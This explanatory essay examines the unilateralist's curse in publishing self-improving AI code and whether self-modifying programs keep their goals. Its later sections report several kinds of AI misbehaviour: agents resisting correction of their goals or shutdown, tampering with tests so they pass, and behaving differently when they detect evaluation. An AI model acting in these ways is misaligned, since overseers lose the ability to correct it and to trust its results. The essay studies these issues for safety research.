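# The unilateralist's curse in releasing self-improving AI code

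## Code that rewrites itself, and what releasing it means

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any member can act alone and each relies on their own error-prone estimate of the common good. Suppose ten research groups have the same AI system, which improves itself by rewriting its own code. Each group wants what is best for the world and has to guess whether publishing the code would do more good than harm. Nine decide that publication is unsafe, but the tenth judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and uploads the code to a public website. Anyone can now download it, just as if all ten groups had voted to publish.

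In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a very similar case about the climate. Each of twenty nations can cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the temperature drops by almost a degree for everybody. That nation may be right. But if the action is a bad idea, each additional party able to take it makes it more likely that someone will misjudge it, and it takes only one such party to impose the result on everyone.

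Self-improving code is hard to judge because it may lack goal preservation, the property that a program's later versions pursue the same goals as the version somebody examined. Ordinary software keeps behaving the same way until a person changes it, but a program that edits itself might not. A group may read the first version carefully and approve it, yet the version running on other people's machines a month later may be quite different.

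### The parts of a self-improving program

Self-improving code is a program that changes its own code, including the part that makes the changes, to perform better. The recent examples are mostly coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. Each is built around an AI model, usually a large language model, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called parameters. The scaffold is the ordinary program code around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. The model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The scaffold lets it open a file or run a command, and determines what it sees next.

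To make such an agent improve itself, a developer adds a test and a loop. The test is a set of scored tasks, such as reported bugs to fix. The loop runs the agent on the test, has it edit its own scaffold, runs the new version, and keeps or discards the change. In one variant, the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a separate model reads the logs of failed tasks and proposes one improvement, which the agent then writes into its own code.

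The phrase "including the part that makes the changes" excludes some earlier systems, which used one program, a "meta-agent", to design other agents but left the meta-agent as its human programmers had written it. Robeyns and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, removed this separation. Their agent, SICA, edits its own codebase to improve its cost, speed and benchmark score, so each round of editing is done by the agent that the previous round produced. They don't count a system as self-improving if its meta-agent only improves something else.

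Developers can change an agent of this sort by retraining the model, which alters θ, or the agent can edit the scaffold, which alters Σ and leaves the model alone. Ren and colleagues describe retraining as slower but more stable, and scaffold editing as typically faster and easier to reverse. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the model stays fixed in every generation and the scaffold is a source-code repository (a folder of program files). This has a safety advantage because people can read each change before they run the new version. Reading a change gives some information about what the program now does, though the paper concedes that it doesn't establish how capable the new version is.

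A program that rewrites its own code stores everything it has learned about improving itself in files that someone can publish. Retraining stores its results in the model's parameters, and publishing those raises separate questions. The concern with source code is the scaffold and the loop, which are small and easy to copy. Someone who downloads a scaffold this year can connect it to a stronger model next year, so its capability can rise without any change to the published code. A holder who wants to estimate the effects of publication therefore has to guess about models that don't exist yet.

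How much a self-improving program needs people depends on how its changes are tested. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around the early 1980s, resembled a modern self-improving agent in that it stored its own rules of thumb as code it could modify and try out. But Ren and colleagues, following a criticism Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, point out that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on the user, who was in effect the test, interpreting the output and weeding out unproductive rules by hand. When an automatic score does that job, the program can keep modifying itself with nobody watching, and the score catches only the kinds of drift it measures.

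The edits accumulate over many rounds. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) paper describes populations of agents that evolve through "persistent, heritable edits to executable scaffolds", so a change in one version passes to the versions built from it. All the versions descended from one copy make up a lineage. The paper also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that an agent's current benchmark score doesn't always match its potential for future self-improvement. If so, testing the current copy is an unreliable way to predict what its descendants will be able to do, let alone what their goals will be.

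### What counts as a release

Releasing code means making its source available so that others can copy, run and change it without the releaser's further consent. Robeyns and colleagues released SICA this way by putting their implementation on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. They had ordinary scientific reasons, and nothing suggests that the release did any harm. But it shows that one group can let strangers start the improvement loop without asking, just by putting up a web page.

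The first obstacle to taking the code back is copying. Each download is complete, so the copies people have already made keep working even if the releaser deletes the public page.

A fork is a separate continuation of a software project under different people. In 2010, developers of the office suite OpenOffice worried about what its new owner, Oracle, would do with it, so they took the code and carried on under the name LibreOffice. The freedom to fork protects users of ordinary software, but with hazardous software it also means that nobody else has to go along when a releaser has second thoughts or issues an urgent fix. Self-improving code forks without anyone choosing to fork it, since each copy that runs its loop starts its own lineage. After enough generations, a fix written for the original may not work on its descendants.

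Even if every copy disappeared, people would still know that the program worked and roughly how, and some of them could write it again. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb was independently reconstructed. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew it, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. The holders of a program therefore include anyone who could write it as well as anyone who has it. In the opening example, the ten groups might be the only ones with the file and still be outnumbered by people who could write the program themselves.

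The nearest thing to a recall is probably withdrawing access to the AI model. A scaffold does nothing without a model, and a company that hosts one can cut off a customer who uses it dangerously. This only works if the company notices and the customer can't switch to another provider or to a model that runs on their own computers. Ren and colleagues wrote that scaffold edits are easy to reverse. That's true for a developer who keeps the old version and can restore it, but it doesn't help with a copy on somebody else's machine.

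Irreversibility makes the curse worse, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse exists even without it, because people waste resources undoing mistakes and the damage may come before anyone notices the problem. Their example from Australia fits anything that multiplies after its release. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one person had to do it, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

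### Code, descriptions and selected access

Publishing a program's code lets other people run it straight away, whereas people who have only a description must first rebuild the program, which takes skill and may fail. In 2009, *Let's reimplement Eurisko*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, suggested that readers rebuild Lenat's program EURISKO from his publications. The poster offered to do it alone if they could get the paper, and another reader then put Lenat's detailed papers online. One reply expressed relief that the source code was unpublished and argued that rebuilding the program would be no service to humanity. The lack of code made EURISKO harder to reproduce, but a determined reader could still hope to rebuild it.

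Bostrom and colleagues make a similar distinction for gene drives, a technique for spreading an altered gene through a wild population. A scientist acting alone could release either an altered organism or the information about how to make one. In another of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne variant of HIV. A dissenting member mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread without his having to hand over a sample.

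The line between describing something and releasing it is blurrier in software than in biology. An appendix to the *Darwin Godel Machine* paper reproduces the prompts for its self-improvement step, which are a working part of the scaffold, so a thorough enough paper is already a partial release. And since these programs are coding agents, a reader with a good description can hand much of the rebuilding to a coding agent. I can't say how much without measurement, but it seems clear that as these agents improve, a description gets closer to being as good as the code.

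A more cautious course is to give access only to selected people, such as outside researchers who look for flaws. If one of the ten groups sends the files to twenty reviewers, thirty parties could then each publish the program, which makes the curse worse. If the reviewers instead study the code on the group's own machines and can't take it away, only the ten groups have copies. The reviewers could still describe what they saw, so this arrangement limits the risk of release but doesn't remove it.

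### The hastiest party

The worry about sharing source code is older than the name "unilateralist's curse". Around the end of 2010, a commenter on LessWrong objected to open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Supporters of open source say that outsiders can inspect the code for errors, but the commenter replied that outsiders can also run it. Sharing the source of a nearly finished AGI would let many parties, rather than one, decide whether the safety measures were good enough to launch. Some might first change the system's goals to suit themselves, and the hastiest party would prevail. The commenter preferred to let trustworthy people study the code in a controlled setting that they couldn't carry it out of, but thought even this was risky because it would reveal that the AGI existed and invite espionage.

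The date comes from the discussion itself, which treats the LibreOffice fork as very recent news. The earliest dated document to use the name seems to be Armstrong's (2012) short technical report *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, an addendum to the main paper. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) then set out the argument as a working paper, three years before the journal version. The comment therefore came first by about two years.

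That argument is slightly different. The commenter was counting the people who could launch a system after its source became public, while the ten groups at the start face the earlier decision of whether to release the source. One optimistic holder is enough to release the code, and after that one hasty user is enough to run it badly. The comment also allows for people acting on a whim, whereas the curse can result from honest mistakes alone. Another LessWrong commenter came closer to the curse, saying they were less afraid of bad guys than of good guys who make mistakes.

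The comment also assumed a system so powerful that a single launch could settle everything. A coding agent that has taught itself to fix more bugs is much less powerful, so the case against publishing it is weaker. Openness has also long had defenders, including Hibbard, who argued in *Open Source AI* that it discourages corruption and lets many people search for errors. The proposed cure for the curse, deferring to consensus rather than acting alone, is not obviously attractive either. In *Unilateralist*, a message to a mailing list in December 2012, Sandberg admitted that he intuitively disliked this conclusion of his own paper.

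Two questions remain. Does the argument hold for the self-improving code people are actually writing, given what they stand to gain by sharing it? If so, which rules of private caution or deference to others would stop the most optimistic holder of the code from deciding for everyone?

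## Why the most optimistic of many well-meaning holders decides

Bostrom and colleagues use a short probability model of the curse to calculate how fast the danger grows as more people hold the code. The simplest version assumes that all holders are equally cautious and that their mistakes are independent. Both assumptions may be wrong for AI researchers.

### The model

Suppose that N holders each decide whether to release the same program. The true value of release, V*, is its net effect on the common good. Nobody knows V*, so each holder estimates it with some error, d, and releases the program if the estimate, V* + d, is above zero.

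F(x) is the probability that a holder's error is at most x. Bostrom and colleagues treat the errors as independent, so knowing one holder's error doesn't help predict another's. In their worked examples, the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A holder is then as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and about two-thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the true value.

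Now take a harmful program, with V* below zero. A holder releases it only if their error is big enough to push the estimate above zero, which means bigger than −V*. Each holder therefore keeps the program private with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N holders keep it private with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability P that at least one of them releases it is whatever remains:

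P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1, a holder has to overestimate the value by more than one unit to make the mistake. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single holder makes it about 15.9% of the time. The table gives the chance of a mistaken release for larger groups and for less or more harmful programs.

| Number of holders | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
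| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

The twenty holders in the bottom row are exactly as careful and as well informed as the single holder in the top row. There are just more of them. (Bostrom and colleagues describe the V* = −1 case as "passing 50% for just four agents". The exact figure is a hair under, so it takes a fifth.)

The bias is toward release, because one holder who is too optimistic is enough to release a bad program. If the program is good, with V* = +1, it stays private only if all ten holders are too pessimistic at once, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred million.

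The unit in the table is the typical size of a holder's error, so V* = −1 describes a program whose harm is about as large as an ordinary mistake in judging it. If the ten holders halved their errors, the program would move to the right-hand column, and the risk would fall from 82.2% to 20.6%. If their errors doubled, the risk would rise to 97.5%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a reason to expect large errors, and therefore a stronger curse, where the stakes are highest. Rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models, and different people's models lead them to very different views.

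In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P approaches 1 as the number of holders grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the program is worse than that maximum. In that case, no holder makes a bad enough mistake to release it. Some programs may be so plainly destructive that no well-meaning person could misjudge them, and the curse doesn't apply to those. Errors that follow a bell curve have no maximum, but it would still take more than 500 holders to reach a 50% chance that someone releases a program with V* = −3. The curse matters most for programs that are moderately harmful and hard to judge.

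The curse also doesn't require holders to be optimists by temperament. Suppose AI researchers are too pessimistic, with estimates that average one unit too low. Ten of them would then release the V* = −1 program 20.6% of the time, much less often than ten unbiased researchers would, but the chance would still rise with every holder added. According to the working paper, the curse might usefully cancel out the pessimism in some intermediate cases, but such cases may be rare.

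The model assumes that the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it, which seems reasonable for source code because a downloaded file works the same whoever uploaded it. It also assumes that each holder decides only once, which is less realistic because a decision not to publish, unlike publishing, can always be reversed. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction of enormous power, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. If holders made an independent error each time they considered the question, ten who each reconsidered once would pose the same risk as twenty who decided once. People who reconsider usually repeat much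 of their earlier reasoning, so the real increase in risk is smaller.

### The highest estimate and the average one

Economists knew a version of this problem from auctions. Several people bid for an item that is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much. The person with the highest estimate wins, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay, which is called the winner's curse. Unlike a bidder, who wants a bargain for themselves, a holder is trying to do what is best for everyone.

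Bidders can avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than their estimates, as perfectly rational bidders already do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues something similar about the unilateralist's curse. It accepts the formal result but stresses that the result depends on holders not being fully rational, since a rational holder would consider what it means that everyone else has held back.

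People do seem to overlook what other people's choices reveal. Holt and Sherman tested this in 1994 with experiments in which people made bids to a seller, and *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) tabulates their results. In the version where this oversight should make people bid too much (a winner's curse), the average bid was 3.78, when about 3.00 was rational. In the version where it should make them bid too little (a "loser's curse"), the average was 0.74, when about 1.00 was rational. In a version where the oversight shouldn't matter, the average was 2.03, almost exactly the rational amount. These were bids for private gain, so the results don't show how large the mistake would be among researchers deciding whether to publish.

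Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a group's majority verdict becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that its members err independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. The curse arises when the members act separately instead of voting. Suppose five holders judge a program with V* = −1, and each is right 84% of the time. A majority would get it wrong only about 3% of the time, but if each holder acts separately, they release the program 57.8% of the time.

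Together, the five have plenty of information about the program, but they waste most of it by acting separately. As the group grows, the average of their estimates tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest estimate tends to get further from it. On average, the highest estimate is 1.16 units too high with five holders, 1.54 with ten, and 1.87 with twenty. If ten holders have a program worth −1, the highest estimate is typically about +0.5, so the program looks worth publishing to the most optimistic holder.

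The whole argument runs in reverse when any one member can block an action. In Norse myth the goddess Hel agrees to free the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. The UN Security Council works in a similar way, since any of its five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Suppose a resolution has a true value of +1 and each member vetoes it if their estimate is below zero. The probability that at least one of them vetoes it is

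1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N

which comes to 57.8% for five members, the same as for five holders and a program worth −1. (Actual vetoes also reflect national interests, so this isn't a forecast.) It follows that giving all ten groups a veto over publication would only turn the problem around. They would almost never release a program worth −1, but they would withhold a program worth +1 about 82% of the time.

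### The most mistaken holder and the least cautious one

So far every holder has released the program whenever it looked even slightly beneficial. Real people differ in how much reassurance they want. A holder's threshold, T, is how good a release must look before they will make it. A holder with a threshold of 1.5 publishes only if their estimate of the value is above 1.5, so they keep a program private with probability F(T − V*). When thresholds differ, the formula becomes

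P = 1 − F(T₁ − V*) × F(T₂ − V*) × … × F(T_N − V*)

In an example with ten holders of a program worth −1, nine are cautious and use a threshold of 1.5, while the tenth uses a threshold of 0. A cautious holder has to overestimate by more than 2.5 units before publishing, which happens 0.6% of the time, so at least one of the nine releases the program about 5.5% of the time. The tenth holder releases it 15.9% of the time. With all ten, the risk of release is about 20.5%.

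One holder with a low threshold is therefore nearly three times as dangerous as nine careful ones. That holder needn't be unusually bad at judging programs. Suppose a careful holder overestimates a program's value by 2 units and puts it at +1. That is below their threshold, so they keep the code private. The tenth holder overestimates by only 1.1, puts the value at +0.1, and publishes, despite having the more accurate estimate.

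The program is released if any holder's error is large enough compared with their own threshold. Saying that the most optimistic holder decides leaves out the thresholds, and saying that the most reckless one decides leaves out the errors. In the example, halving everyone's errors would cut the risk from 20.5% to about 2.3%. Persuading the tenth holder to use the same threshold as the others would cut it to 6.0%, even if nobody learned anything new about the program. But a group that sets its thresholds too high will also lose good programs.

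The two historical cases from earlier seem to differ in this respect. Thomas Austin misjudged what his rabbits would do. The staff of the *Progressive* accepted that their hydrogen-bomb article could help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa acquire the bomb, but argued that weakening nuclear secrecy was worth the risk. Their disagreement with the four governments that had kept the secret may have been about how much risk to accept, which is closer to having a low threshold than to making a factual error. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

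### When holders make the same mistakes

The numbers in the table depend heavily on the groups' errors being independent. At the other extreme, all ten groups use the same test, read the same papers and reach exactly the same estimate. They are then either all right or all wrong, so the chance of releasing a program worth −1 stays at 15.9% however many groups hold it.

Real cases lie somewhere between. One way to represent this is to split each holder's error into a part that everyone shares, c, and a private part, e:

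d = √ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × e

Here c and e each follow the same bell curve as before, and ρ is the correlation between any two holders' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. With ρ = 0.5, at least one of ten holders releases the program worth −1 about 54% of the time, roughly the same as with four or five independent holders. With a hundred holders, the figure rises to about 84%, so partial correlation slows the growth of the curse but doesn't stop it.

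AI researchers might all be wrong in the same way because they rely on the same measurements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. It also points out that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. If a program behaves well during a test and badly afterwards, every group that runs the test will be falsely reassured. Groups whose agents use the same underlying AI model are also likely to share some blind spots.

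Researchers may also share attitudes. Armstrong discusses scientists who altered flu viruses in ways that carried a small risk of disaster. When outsiders challenged them, they tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviews by researchers with closely aligned priorities. Such reviews can catch careless slips but will probably miss mistakes that follow from the shared priorities.

On the other hand, AI researchers disagree widely about danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The other 60% presumably thought it less likely, though most of the experts could read the same published research. A survey of forecasts doesn't measure the correlation between release decisions, but it makes the fully shared case look unrealistic. I suspect the correlation is substantial but well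 short of 1, which would make the risk from ten holders much lower than 82% and much higher than 16%.

When holders share errors, a single holder is less likely to publish against the judgment of the rest. But if the shared part of the error is too optimistic, the whole group wants to publish and there may be nobody left to object. Asking nine colleagues for their opinion is a good safeguard against your own private mistake, but it doesn't help when all ten of you are making the same one.

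### Races and malicious releases

Unlike an arms race, the unilateralist's curse doesn't need a prize for coming first, because a well-meaning holder would be just as happy if somebody else published the code. The two are easy to confuse because both end with somebody acting too soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe racing as investing heavily in AI while giving safety a lower priority, in order to develop AGI first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the prize as a separate variable, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything.

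A race also doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers who can each deploy an AGI. Suppose deploying costs 1 and the system is worth 6 to whoever deploys it first. It has a 50% chance of going wrong, in which case both developers lose 10 and there is no prize. The first to deploy expects to gain 3 from the prize, lose 5 from the possible catastrophe and pay the cost of 1, for a total of −3. The developer who waits gets no prize and still faces the catastrophe, for an expected total of −5. Deploying is bad for both, but each would rather deploy than let the other go first. The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whether a developer leads or waits, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't change which option is better. The developers would still race if they knew all these numbers exactly, whereas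 perfect information would end the curse.

Some recent papers apply the name "unilateralist's curse" to races anyway. Rendall and colleagues use it in arguing that the least cautious party determines the outcome. Tan uses it for developers who each believe their own safety measures are better than their rival's, and so hurry to deploy first for the good of the world. Tan's case is closer to the original model, because the developers mean well and at least one of them must be wrong. But they hurry because they think it matters who acts, whereas holders in the original model go ahead because they think the action itself is good, and it makes no difference which of them acts.

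For source code, the two problems may even have opposite effects. Publishing a program gives it to rivals, so a developer who only wants to win a race usually has a reason to keep it secret, though a company might publish its code to attract users. A self-interested holder can correctly see that publishing would benefit them and ignore the harm to everyone else, or they can overestimate even the benefit to themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good* had the impression that seeing the curse as bad mostly relies on assuming that everyone is acting for the common good.

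Malicious release breaks that assumption. Someone who wants to cause damage may estimate V* perfectly and publish because it is negative. The risk still grows with the number of holders. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious holder is about 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred. So an increase in risk with wider access doesn't show that the curse is at work. Advice to be more cautious can help a holder who honestly misjudges a program, but a malicious holder will ignore it, and better information about the harm may only help them choose what to publish.

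## Whether a program can keep its goals while rewriting itself

Someone who approves the first version of a self-improving program would want later versions to keep the same goal. There is an old argument that they will, provided the program is capable enough. Suppose a program that aims to win chess games could rewrite itself to aim for draws. Its later versions would win less often, so the rewrite would be a mistake by the standard of its current goal, and a program that is good at choosing actions wouldn't make it.

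*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes several "drives", or tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* classes goal protection as a form of self-preservation. A system with new goals would pursue those instead, which is almost as bad for the old goals as switching the system off.

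The argument works only if the program's goals are definite enough to protect. Omohundro expected self-improvement to make them definite, because a system that examines itself will try to clarify its goals. His example, in a talk that Self-Aware Systems posted as *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), is a chess program that also has to play checkers. It must decide which game to play now, and it can do so with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number based on how desirable it is.

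### Which agents protect their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it fails for some kinds of agent. In their model, each action both affects the world and sets the utility function (or the policy, the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, so whether it keeps its goals depends on how it values the changes.

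Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that resets its utility function to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent expects 0.6 per move if it plays well and 0.1 if it plays carelessly, and that each move counts for 90% as much as the one before. Playing well forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, playing carelessly is worth 1, and a constant utility of 1 is worth 10. Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent, which would value the reset as follows (ignoring the turn it takes to type the command).

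| Agent | How it values the future | Playing on | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will keep playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the reset would change its play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and people may struggle to stop it. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command, so it might wreck itself by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will perform just as well as measured by the original utility function. It can still rewrite itself in ways that don't harm the goal, such as to run faster.

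The drive that Omohundro described depends on the agent foreseeing what its changes will do and judging them by its current goal. A coding agent that edits its scaffold and then runs a test to find out what happened doesn't meet the first condition. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the consequences of each change, and they list relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

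Under the theorem, the realistic agent won't alter its utility function, but the proof doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports a win. Similarly, a coding agent could leave its instruction to pass the tests unchanged and rewrite the tests instead.

A preserved goal may be the wrong one. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function and want to fix it, the realistic agent will resist, because it judges the correction by its current goal and sees another harmful rewrite. It is also unsafe to give the agent a provisional goal to refine as it learns more about what people want. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent may then change itself into one that no longer learns.

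### Proof before every rewrite

The most thorough way to ensure that a program makes only good changes to itself is to require it to prove that each one is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how such a program could work. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, initial code, rewards and whatever is known about its surroundings. The searcher generates possible rewrites together with possible proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The program then carries out that rewrite, which may replace any part of it, including the searcher.

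A Gödel machine rewrites its code only if it can prove that doing so is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Because the proof must show that the rewrite beats waiting for a better one, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms. The same test applies to goals, so the machine can change its utility function only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. The realistic agent also judges changes by its current utility function, but the Gödel machine requires a proof.

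The machine doesn't have to keep its safeguards, though. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task where repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the greatest reward. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would keep its goal but lose the part that would have checked any later change.

Some of the proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, the machine only has to show that the time saved outweighs the negligible time spent on the change, without calculating the exact utility of switching. But Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time would have to pass up some improvements. A real machine must also pass up those whose benefit it can't prove with the time and memory it has.

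The greater difficulty for today's programs is finding suitable axioms. Suppose a coding agent wants to reword the instructions it sends to its language model. To prove that the new wording will fix more bugs, it would need axioms that predict how the model will respond and which bugs people will report, and nobody can write those down. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Developers have settled for estimates. The Darwin Godel Machine is partly named after Schmidhuber's machine, but it judges its edits by benchmark scores instead of proofs.

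### The Löbian obstacle

Even if proofs were plentiful, a program that replaces its own proof checker would have to trust proofs that its successor hasn't produced yet. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem with "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward version.

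Löb's theorem applies to any formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S.

Suppose a program controls a valve and opens it only after proving S, the statement "opening the valve is safe". The program is evaluating a faster replacement that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can verify that the replacement will open the valve only after proving S. To approve the replacement on those grounds, it must also prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can also prove S. The program can therefore approve the replacement's decision only where it could have made the same decision itself, which defeats the purpose of a better replacement.

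To guarantee that everything its replacement might ever prove is true, a program would have to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for every statement S, including "0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, so its proofs would be worthless.

The theorem itself has a short proof, which uses a sentence L constructed to mean "if L is provable, then S".

1. Assume that the system proves "if S is provable, then S".
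2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Putting that together with L gives S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
3. From steps 1 and 2, if L is provable, then S.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 3 gives S.

The problem does not depend on arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent in the same way once they allow sentences that refer to themselves.

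Requiring a proof of safety for every modification leaves a problem when a program replaces its own proof checker. *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a LessWrong discussion, answers a critic who suggested this requirement and didn't much mind that it would rule out some safe changes nobody can prove safe. The reply is that the research began with this strategy and that the lost changes aren't the problem. If an edit speeds up a sorting routine, the existing checker can examine the proof and approve it, but if the edit replaces the checker, the old checker has to endorse all the new one's future verdicts.

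### Ways round it, and what they cost

A formal system can consistently verify the soundness of a weaker one. A program could therefore approve a successor that reasons from slightly fewer assumptions, and that successor could approve a still weaker one, but a program that starts with ten levels of strength to lose can only be rewritten this way ten times. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this limit by constructing two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. However, these agents only check that an action meets a set condition, whereas a utility maximiser would look for the best action.

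*Paradoxes of rational agency* also describes a simpler approach, restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. A developer could freeze the checker and let the program edit everything else. The program would then never have to verify a new checker, but it also couldn't fix any mistakes in the old one.

Another option is to weaken the logic. Löb's proof needs a few rules about provability and a self-referring sentence, so a logic that gives up one of these can avoid its conclusion. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two such logics and describes them as defensible models of human-like knowledge and belief. However, the agent loses some inferences about its own reasoning that seem harmless.

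In James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), the program still relies on proofs, but it accepts a successor once it proves that a proof of safety will exist, without proving safety directly. Payor summarises the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. The program can't in general infer "this is safe" from "there will be a proof that this is safe", so the people who run it have to make that inference by trusting its axioms.

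The most active line of work replaces proof with probability. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason probabilistically, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) used this to sketch tiling theorems. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face. The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unmodified. The agent needs to know only that it will make its later choices by the same rule, not what those choices will be. This matters because *Seeking Collaborators* says that trusting someone is easy if you can anticipate everything they will do, but that this isn't at all realistic.

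The theorem rests on severe assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and can't force any further self-modification, so the theorem doesn't cover the long chains of rewrites that self-improving code is meant to produce. Demski and colleagues think they can loosen this restriction a good deal but expect some limit to remain, because an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea if it never sees all the consequences. The agent must also know how valuable its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it.

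The agent must also be able to coordinate with itself, which can fail in quite simple cases. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button twice and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too and ends up with $5. An agent with this problem has a good reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that the agent doesn't have it.

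*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unrefereed follow-up, tries to remove the need for foreknowledge. In its version, the agent's errors about its later choices carry over into the result without growing, and their average falls towards zero as the agent learns. That is progress, but an average close to zero still allows an occasional bad rewrite, and one may be enough to change the goal permanently.

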